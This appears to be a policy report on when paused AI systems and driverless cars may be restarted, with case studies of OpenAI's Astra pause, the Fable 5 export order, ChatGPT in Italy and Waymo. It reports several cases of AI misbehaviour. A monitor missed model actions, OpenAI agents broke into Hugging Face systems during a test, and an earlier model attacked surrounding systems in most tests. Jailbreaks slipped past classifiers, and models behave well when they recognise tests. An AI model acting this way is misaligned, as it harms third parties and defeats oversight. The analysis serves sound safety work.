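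The replay is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same bad action, partly because the company could not recreate each situation perfectly. It also did not publish the size of the set. If there were 20 serious attempts and the monitor caught all of them, its true miss rate on such attempts could still be as high as 14%.

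The severity ratings also depend on what OpenAI counted. In one missed case, the model issued a command that could have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and nothing happened. The incident is minor if severity means the damage done, but perhaps not if it means the damage the command would have done if it had worked. Restart criteria should specify which definition the approver must use.

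Critics objected that OpenAI had not published the standard it applied in making the decision. They pointed out that a company can follow its review process perfectly and still leave outsiders not knowing what would have kept the model off. This seems right, since "considerably more" could mean an improvement from 10% to 40% or from 50% to 99%, and nobody outside the company knows which missed action would have been serious enough to prevent the restart. The decision may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI restored access only to a limited group inside the company and could withdraw it.

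### What resumed after the August training pause

The day after OpenAI published that account, it disclosed a separate incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it uses on its public products. It concluded from retrospective tests that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Approval to restart a system with its safeguards on should therefore not cover running it with them off. The criteria should list each setting in which the system may run.

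On 7 August, OpenAI announced a second concern, about Astra's cybersecurity abilities, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed how far it had slowed its research because of both concerns. Most of this was a pause in development, but the order in which work resumed is useful to anyone restarting a deployed system.

| What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
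|---|---|
| Frontier models in its research clusters running code or using tools that could reach the internet | A restricted way of running code returned "fairly quickly"; OpenAI then decided on each workload separately |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The pause lasted two weeks; smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
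| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

Research workloads had to move to more isolated computing environments before they could resume, and safety research moved first. An auditor could verify a condition like this by checking where each workload runs. Moving safety research first also makes sense if it helps show whether everything else can restart.

The pause was costly, though work on customers' products continued. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power just to investigate the break-in. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays" from the new security standards.

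The condition for restarting the largest run was less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended. Ten days later it restarted the run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the new safety and security requirements were in place but describes them only in general terms.

The same post contains a good example of a test built from an incident. OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. The earlier model's result shows that the test can detect the fault. But OpenAI reported the percentages without the number of tests, and zero attempts in ten tests would be much weaker evidence than zero in a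 thousand.

OpenAI has partly answered its critics. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), a research vice president said that requirements for safe development existed and varied with the level of risk. Those requirements may well be good, but OpenAI could still publish them in a table with one row for each risk level. In September, OpenAI went further and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. The release improves the public record of failures but doesn't set a standard for restarting after one.

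### Safety cases and shared thresholds

A developer can meet every criterion on the list and still have a dangerous system if the criteria share a weakness. For example, if the chatbot's repair, tests and monitor all look for the word "gas", all three will miss a message saying that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs.

A safety case should reveal any failures that the repair and the monitor share. The developer starts with a claim, such as "the chatbot is acceptably safe for customers who may have a gas leak", then breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. One smaller claim would be that the monitor catches what the repair misses, and the developer would have to explain why the two would not fail on the same conversation. Because the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed, the approver should appoint somebody to look for the assumption most likely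 to be wrong.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Its first guidelines, written for training, cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. A company could use the same headings in its criteria for restarting a product.

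A safety case still needs a number for "acceptably safe". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss thresholds that limit risk directly. For example, a threshold might cap how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. That risk is closer to what the public cares about than a test score is, but it is harder to measure.

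*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn companies' differently worded thresholds into common minimum ones that an auditor could check. Two of its recommendations apply directly to restarts. The developer should fix the number of trials and the test setup in advance, and report a range instead of a single figure.

Their main example is a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. If a model completes the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%. They propose stricter safeguards once the lower end of that range is above zero, which in practice means after one complete success. For a restart, the approver should look at the upper end instead. Ten attempts can be enough to trigger a pause, but a repaired model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of 26%, so a restart should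 require far more attempts.

The test setup matters because models complete more of the attack when they have more computing power. Success in these tests rose by up to 59% when testers allowed 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore make a repaired model look safer by testing it with less computing power than a real attacker would use.

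Anterola and colleagues say their threshold should trigger closer scrutiny and is not a rule for releasing a model. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. A restart in that case would depend more on restricting access, and the developer would have to prove that the restrictions work, for instance by measuring how often its identity checks let the wrong person through.

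### Criteria for the heating company's chatbot

Suppose 2,000 customers a week describe a possible gas leak to the chatbot. Before the pause, one answer in ten was dangerous, and each dangerous answer did $250,000 of harm on average, which gives the $50 million a week used earlier. The company has retrained the chatbot to tell these customers to leave the building and call the gas emergency line, and then to transfer them to a person. With people handling the gas questions, the service is worth $1.8 million a week. The service breaks even if about one answer in 280 is dangerous, and the regulator sets the restart threshold at one in 1,000 to leave a margin.

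The criteria could fit on one page.

1. **Cause:** The company trains one copy of the chatbot with the suspect manuals and one without. In 500 conversations about leaks, the first gives at least 25 dangerous answers and the second gives none.
2. **Fix:** The repaired chatbot gets through 3,000 new test conversations about possible leaks without a dangerous answer. Outsiders write at least 2,000 of them, and the rest come from real conversations before the pause. The old version gives at least 150 dangerous answers to the same 3,000.
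3. **New faults:** On 1,000 questions each about carbon monoxide, electrical faults and frozen pipes, no score falls by more than two percentage points.
4. **Monitoring:** A separate program searches every conversation for signs of a leak, and a gas engineer sees each suspected miss within 30 minutes. The program finds all 60 leaks that testers plant without warning.
5. **Fallback and stop:** In an unannounced drill at the busiest hour, the duty engineer switches the chatbot off within five minutes, and trained staff answer every gas call within one minute.
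6. **Approver:** A named inspector at the regulator, or her named deputy, decides within 30 days. The chatbot stays off if she misses the deadline, and the case passes to a named senior official.
7. **Stopping again:** The duty engineer switches the chatbot off after two dangerous answers in a calendar week, after any injury, or if the monitor fails for an hour.
8. **Record:** The company files its test plan before testing and every result afterwards. It contacts every customer who received dangerous advice. The approval covers only the version tested.

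The monitor in item 4 has to search all conversations, because the dangerous ones are those the chatbot did not recognise as gas leaks. If the monitor finds all 60 of 60 planted leaks, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of leaks like the planted ones.

The stopping rule in item 7 allows for an occasional dangerous answer. If the true rate is one dangerous answer in 10,000, two will occur in the same week about once a year. If the rate is one in 250, the chance of at least two in the first week is over 99%.

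### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer at rate *r*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* of about 3/*r*, so it takes about 3,000 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. A gas engineer who spent two minutes on each answer could mark them all in 100 hours.

A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations still has a 26% chance of failing a test that allows none in 3,000. The regulator could instead allow one dangerous answer in 4,750 conversations, which gives the same confidence and would pass that chatbot 92% of the time. But it has to choose the test beforehand, because if the company may extend the test to 4,750 conversations after one dangerous answer in the first 3,000, a chatbot whose rate of dangerous answers is exactly at the limit passes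 about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a clean trial weaker evidence. If the chatbot recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, 3,000 clean trials count as only about 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A failed test still counts fully, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice even when it recognises a test will probably give it to customers too. Besides replaying real conversations, the regulator can count test conversations planted without telling the chatbot's operators.

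The bound also applies only to conversations like the ones tested, and it treats all dangerous answers as equally harmful. Suppose one leak conversation in 50,000 leads the chatbot to give advice that destroys a block of flats, at a cost of $500 million. With 2,000 such conversations a week, that would happen about twice a year and cost an average of $20 million a week, 11 times what the service is worth. There is a 94% chance that this failure would not appear in the 3,000 trials. To show that it was rare enough to be worth the risk, the company would need about 1.7 million trials without a failure, which would take nearly 56,000 hours to mark.

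Nobody will run that test, so the regulator needs a different kind of condition for the worst failures. It could pay outsiders to search for conversations that produce one, instead of sampling ordinary conversations. It could also require a simple program, with no AI in it, that blocks any reply telling a customer to light or relight an appliance. Engineers can check every line of such a program. The company would lose a little convenience, because customers with a harmless pilot-light problem would have to phone.

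## Restarting after a government order: Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority took OpenAI's ChatGPT offline in 2023, and the US Commerce Department did the same to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Both agencies later let the services return, but only the Italian authority published what the company had to do first.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
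|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | US export-control law | EU data-protection law |
| Stated reason | Foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models | Unlawful use of personal data, false statements about people, no age check |
| Published conditions for return | None | A dated list, 12 days after the order |
| Who had to prove what | Anthropic had to satisfy the department, with no stated standard | OpenAI had to show that it had taken the listed steps |
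| Time offline | About 18 days for Fable 5, and at least 14 for Mythos 5 | Four weeks |
| What changed | A new filter and promises of cooperation | Privacy notices, opt-outs and an age question |

### A licence requirement that switched off two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

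Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national access to either model (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

The order therefore affected many more users than its text covered. This may have been intentional, since a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had first asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. But an authority that wants to restrict only some users should ask, before it signs an order, how the company will identify those users and how long it will need to set that up.

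The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The department has used such notices fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. But an export-control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said this was the department's first use of a 2018 power over emerging technologies. Others doubted that the power applied, because people use these models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

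Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Dawn reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models. Both can be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

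### What the two sides said about the hazard

A report from Amazon triggered the order. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets around its safeguards. The two sides describe it very differently.

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A senior White House official quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, backed the order and thought Anthropic could easily resolve the problem. Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything.

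Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models that it tried on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that ordinary defenders would ask those questions. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

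If Anthropic is right, the pause prevented little harm, because anybody could have got the same help elsewhere. The *L* in the restart calculation should count only the harm that keeping the system off would avoid. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in the report, not how much further a determined attacker could have taken the same technique, which was what worried the officials. Amazon declined to share details of its discussions with governments, so outsiders have mostly had to choose between the accounts of two interested parties.

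The pause also harmed security, because network defenders lost Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI oversight, argued that the shutdown had not improved safety and called export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had.

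On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the requirement, the timetable and the name of whoever would decide. A suspension order should contain this information, but Anthropic's users and competitors didn't have it six days into the pause. The following month, one of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which also lists no conditions for lifting an order.

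The Commerce Department seems not to have regarded this as a gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

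### What changed before the models returned

Lutnick gave permission in two letters. In the first, on 26 June, he allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back before the public version, Fable 5. That order makes sense if the worry was about who might be using the model. In the second letter, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

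By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and these go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't work out how much less useful the change made Fable 5.

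Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic might notice a user who made that many. Still, the approver should ask how often a persistent attacker succeeds, as well as how often a single attempt does. The figure also covers only the reported technique, not variants.

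CAISI tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers looked at both the old and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only the company's account of this finding. It also does little to support the repair, because the old safeguards, which were in place when the government stopped the model, apparently earned the same praise. Separate findings on each version would have shown whether the new classifier made a difference.

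Besides the classifier, the settlement included a good deal of promised cooperation from Anthropic, some of it unrelated to the jailbreak. The table groups the measures by how closely they relate to the hazard and by what is known about whether the government required them.

| Measure | Connection with the hazard | Known to have been required? |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Direct | Probably, though no quoted passage of either letter mentions it |
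| Detect and fix security risks in the models | Direct but general | Yes |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Partial | Yes |
| Work with the government on protocols for these and future models | Mostly wider | Yes |
| Early government access to future models and their safeguards | Wider | Not known |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Wider | Not known |
| A shared standard for the industry | Wider | Not known |

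The three entries marked "yes" come from Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). There may have been other commitments, because the letter introduced them with the words "among other things", as quoted in *The Trump Administration Is Lifting Its Export Controls* (Lowell, 2026). The classifier is marked "probably" because US officials had told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources in a story carried by Fortune (2026). Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the officials.

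Some cooperation with the government is relevant to whether a model is safe to restart. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and the harm from these will depend partly on how quickly the company learns of them and responds. An official who felt dismissed in June could reasonably want a promise to do both quickly. But giving the government computing power for research doesn't make Fable 5 safer in July. Executive Order 14,409 lets developers choose whether the government tests a model before release, but a company would find it hard to refuse while its main product is offline and it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

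Kessler's testimony gives some support to that worry. When asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. The digital-rights group EFF went further, arguing that the government was singling out a company it already disliked, after Anthropic had refused some military uses of its models. The public evidence doesn't show whether that was the motive. Published criteria would have made the accusation easier to test, because anyone could have compared the government's demands with the hazard.

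The restart is also provisional. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, so a hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 still can't tell what would make the model unavailable again.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common way to describe a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions.

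- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** On how many different tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

Assessors add the four scores to get a level. They may then raise it, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores.

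Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when nothing else could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was roughly zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, while the officials' account would put it near the top of the scale. The scale wouldn't have settled the disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to whether other available models can do the same things, which testers can measure in a few days.

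A regulator should be careful about adopting the scale as it stands. Anthropic helped write it just after a dispute in which its main defence was that other models could do the same, and the scale gives that defence decisive weight. The baseline also moves with what other models can do. If three companies' models can all help with an attack, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, and each company can point to the other two. The draft also doesn't set the levels at which a model should be paused or may return. A regulator could add them, for example by pausing a model at CJS-3 and allowing it to return only when outside testers can find nothing above CJS-1.

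### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It issued the order without a prior hearing, using its power under EU data-protection law to limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently.

Italy's data protection authority said that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data or shown a lawful basis for training its models on it. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages even though its terms set a minimum age of 13. The authority also cited a leak of some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days before the order. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and refunded paying subscribers there.

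The order was temporary but had no end date, which made it default-off. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about the problems. After meeting with OpenAI by video, the Garante adopted a list of demands on 11 April. It would lift the suspension if OpenAI met those due by 30 April.

| Demand | Due | Position when ChatGPT returned on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Done |
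| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | OpenAI relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Done, with an online form |
| Let people correct or erase false statements | 30 April | Erasure offered; OpenAI said correction was technically impossible |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Done |
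| Run a public information campaign | Start by 15 May | Still to come |
| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, working by 30 September | Still to come |

The Garante sensibly divided its demands into those OpenAI had to meet before returning and those it could meet later. A working age-verification system would have taken months, so requiring one before return would have kept every Italian adult waiting. The Garante also accepted less than it had asked for on false statements, and it could do so openly because the original demand was public.

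Most of these conditions were easy to check, since anyone could visit the website and see whether the form was there. They also left the model mostly unchanged, because OpenAI had trained it on the disputed data and did not have to retrain it. The Garante in effect let people use the service while it continued to investigate whether the training had been lawful.

In December 2024, the authority announced a fine of €15 million, partly for training without an adequate legal basis, and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after ChatGPT had returned. An ordinary appeal this slow can do little for a company whose service is suspended. The annulment doesn't show that the pause was wrong, because the fine was a separate decision.

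People could also get around the Italian order. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. A national pause on an online service may therefore cause less disruption, and protect fewer people, than it seems to.

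The comparison with Fable 5 only partly favours published conditions. The list gave OpenAI and its customers a good idea of when ChatGPT might return and what would bring it back, but ChatGPT was off for ten days longer than Fable 5. A privacy notice is also easier to specify in advance than protection against jailbreaks nobody has invented yet.

### What a judge asks of a blanket stop

A US case about oil drilling shows what a court can demand of an emergency order. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month stop to drilling in more than 500 feet of water. The order halted work on 33 wells and blocked new permits.

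Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the drilling industry, sued with several other companies. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, the federal judge Martin Feldman suspended the moratorium on 22 June with a preliminary injunction. He found that the companies would probably succeed in showing that the order was arbitrary, because the department had not connected its evidence with the order. He didn't doubt that the spill was a disaster or that the department could stop dangerous drilling.

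The department's safety report discussed the accident and recommended improvements, but it didn't analyse the danger from the other rigs or explain how long the improvements would take. It therefore didn't support stopping all the rigs for six months. Feldman also couldn't see how the studies it cited led to a limit of 500 feet. The summary implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but several of them publicly denied doing so.

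Feldman asked whether all aircraft are dangerous because one was. Sometimes a whole type is dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX was, because every aircraft of that type ran the same faulty software. An authority that wants to stop a whole class of AI systems should therefore say what those systems have in common. In June 2026, a judge applying Feldman's approach might have asked why a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards justified stopping Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted users.

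Salazar responded by withdrawing the moratorium and issuing another on 12 July. The new one ran until 30 November and defined its scope by drilling equipment instead of water depth. Feldman later held the department in contempt for persisting with a moratorium, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction had not prohibited a new order. The problem in *SEC v. Sloan* was a string of short suspensions based on one set of facts. Salazar's second order stopped much the same drilling as his first, but he had at least gathered more evidence and given much fuller reasons.

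The department lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. It did not approve the first new well of the kind it had stopped until 28 February 2011, because companies first had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout. An order can end long before the activity restarts if the company also needs a permit, so the order should list any permits required.

Anthropic could not easily have brought a case like Hornbeck's. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute Feldman applied. A company can still argue that an export control breaches the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but it will struggle to get a judge to consider whether the department's reasons were good enough.

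### What to put in the order

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks a trusted process for evaluating advanced models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Until legislators create that process, an official can write much of it into an order.

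1. **Reasons.** The order should identify the hazard and the evidence, and explain why a narrower measure wouldn't do. For Fable 5, one narrower measure would have been to send all security-related programming requests to an older model until the new classifier was ready. If the evidence is secret, the authority can show it to the company's cleared staff and publish a summary.
2. **Criteria.** Conditions for returning belong in one list and duties that can follow later in another, as in Italy. Neither should include anything that doesn't affect the hazard. If the authority wants wider cooperation, it should ask for it separately, and the restart shouldn't depend on the answer. The order should also specify what would bring the pause back.
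3. **Reviewer.** One person should decide, on the basis of tests by a named body that publishes its own conclusions. CAISI could have issued a one-page finding on Fable 5 without revealing how the jailbreak worked.
4. **Reply deadline.** The Garante gave OpenAI dates but set none for its own decision, and Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice". The authority should have to answer within a fixed number of days of receiving the company's evidence. For a repair as narrow as the new classifier, a week would probably be enough.
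5. **Appeal.** Feldman ruled 25 days after Salazar's order, which is fast for a court but a week longer than Fable 5 was offline. A useful appeal against an AI pause needs a first hearing within days, before someone who can see the evidence and change the order's scope. Customers who depend on the system should be able to bring one too. Hornbeck owned ships, not wells, and might have gone without work for six months if only the drillers could have sued.

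## Bringing a system back in stages and stopping it again: driverless cars

In a **staged return**, the operator restores a system in steps, by user group, place or function, and checks the results of each step before taking the next. This suits driverless cars because a car can be competent on one kind of road and dangerous on another. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, brought its cars back to US freeways in stages in the summer of 2026, but by mid-November they were off the freeways again because of the same kind of failure that had led to the first pause.

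### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The April to June 2026 dates below come from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
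| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricts freeway driving until the company responds better to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall the software on 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | The cars receive new software, and freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
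| 29 July | Public freeway rides return, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways |

Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, before the two pauses that news reports usually count, in May and November. The April and May failures did the same kind of harm but had different causes. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at the entrance to planned roadworks, a failure that a better list of planned closures could help prevent. In the Bay Area, they entered roadworks from the next lane, either because they did not recognise the roadworks or because the software gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) described his car speeding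 up among construction trucks, with police in pursuit.

The June software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car if it might be in them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car in roadworks. Its cars then drove on freeways for about five weeks before the company readmitted the public. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval, and Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were to follow Phoenix.

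The Highway 101 failure came 99 days after the public return. In the Interstate 280 incident, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The June software had improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detected that it might be in roadworks, so the repair may not have covered this incident.

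### Who approved the return

Public records don't show who decided that the cars were ready to return to freeways. In the recall report, Waymo attributed both restrictions to its Field Safety Committee and the recall to its Safety Board, but gave only a date for the return. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA acknowledged the recall but didn't approve the repair, and recall law doesn't require it to.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, but its role is less clear. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesman said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May failures. He may have meant that the DMV had restricted Waymo's permits, or only that Waymo had restricted itself. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Waymo called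 the May restriction voluntary and said it had notified state and federal regulators.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 8 June, also supports Waymo's description. It counts only two DMV actions against makers of driverless cars, neither against Waymo. The DMV therefore probably hadn't formally restricted Waymo by then, unless the paper counted only suspensions. It may still have restricted the company later in June, or informally reviewed its evidence before the cars returned.

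Whether the DMV checked the repair affects what should change after the failure. If it did, its check missed something and needs improving, but if it did not, the first thing to try is an outside check. A regulator could avoid this uncertainty by publishing a short notice of each restart that names the person who approved it and the evidence they saw.

### The November restriction

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted the company's permits for both public service and driverless testing. The restriction lasts until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective" action. The restricted driving therefore stays off by default, and Waymo has to prove that the repair works.

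Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will then decide whether the cars can return. It had given no timetable by 18 November, and the restriction was apparently still in force in early December.

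The first two subjects follow from the incidents, but "other situations" could include almost anything on a freeway. The DMV also did not announce what failure rate or amount of testing would be enough. Waymo could spend months addressing roadworks and then learn that the DMV wanted more evidence about debris or heavy rain. The DMV could fix this by listing the situations it wants tested and the result it would accept for each.

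Waymo can at least collect the evidence. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which the order allows. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

The order took effect on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until 17 November. A road crew deciding how to protect a work site that week would have wanted to know that the state considered the cars an imminent hazard. The state has little reason to delay publishing such an order, since the company already knows about it.

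### California's narrower restrictions

Until 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. The rules it adopted on 28 April that year let it impose smaller restrictions, such as limiting the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or requiring a person in each car. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists limits on speed and weather. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

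Barring Waymo from freeways left its service running on ordinary streets, with more than half a million trips a week across its markets. Riders mainly lose time because their journeys are slower. Because so little benefit is lost, the restart limit, *B*/*L*, is low, and the DMV can reasonably demand strong proof. If the DMV had suspended the whole service, riders and the company would have lost far more with every week of further testing. The cars also drive more miles on ordinary streets during the restriction, so the department should count any extra crashes there as a harm of the restriction.

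The restriction is still broader than the hazard. The DMV could have barred the cars only from freeways with planned closures, or only at night, when much roadwork takes place. But the cars would then have had to identify where the closures were, which was part of the problem. The broader rule is easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway.

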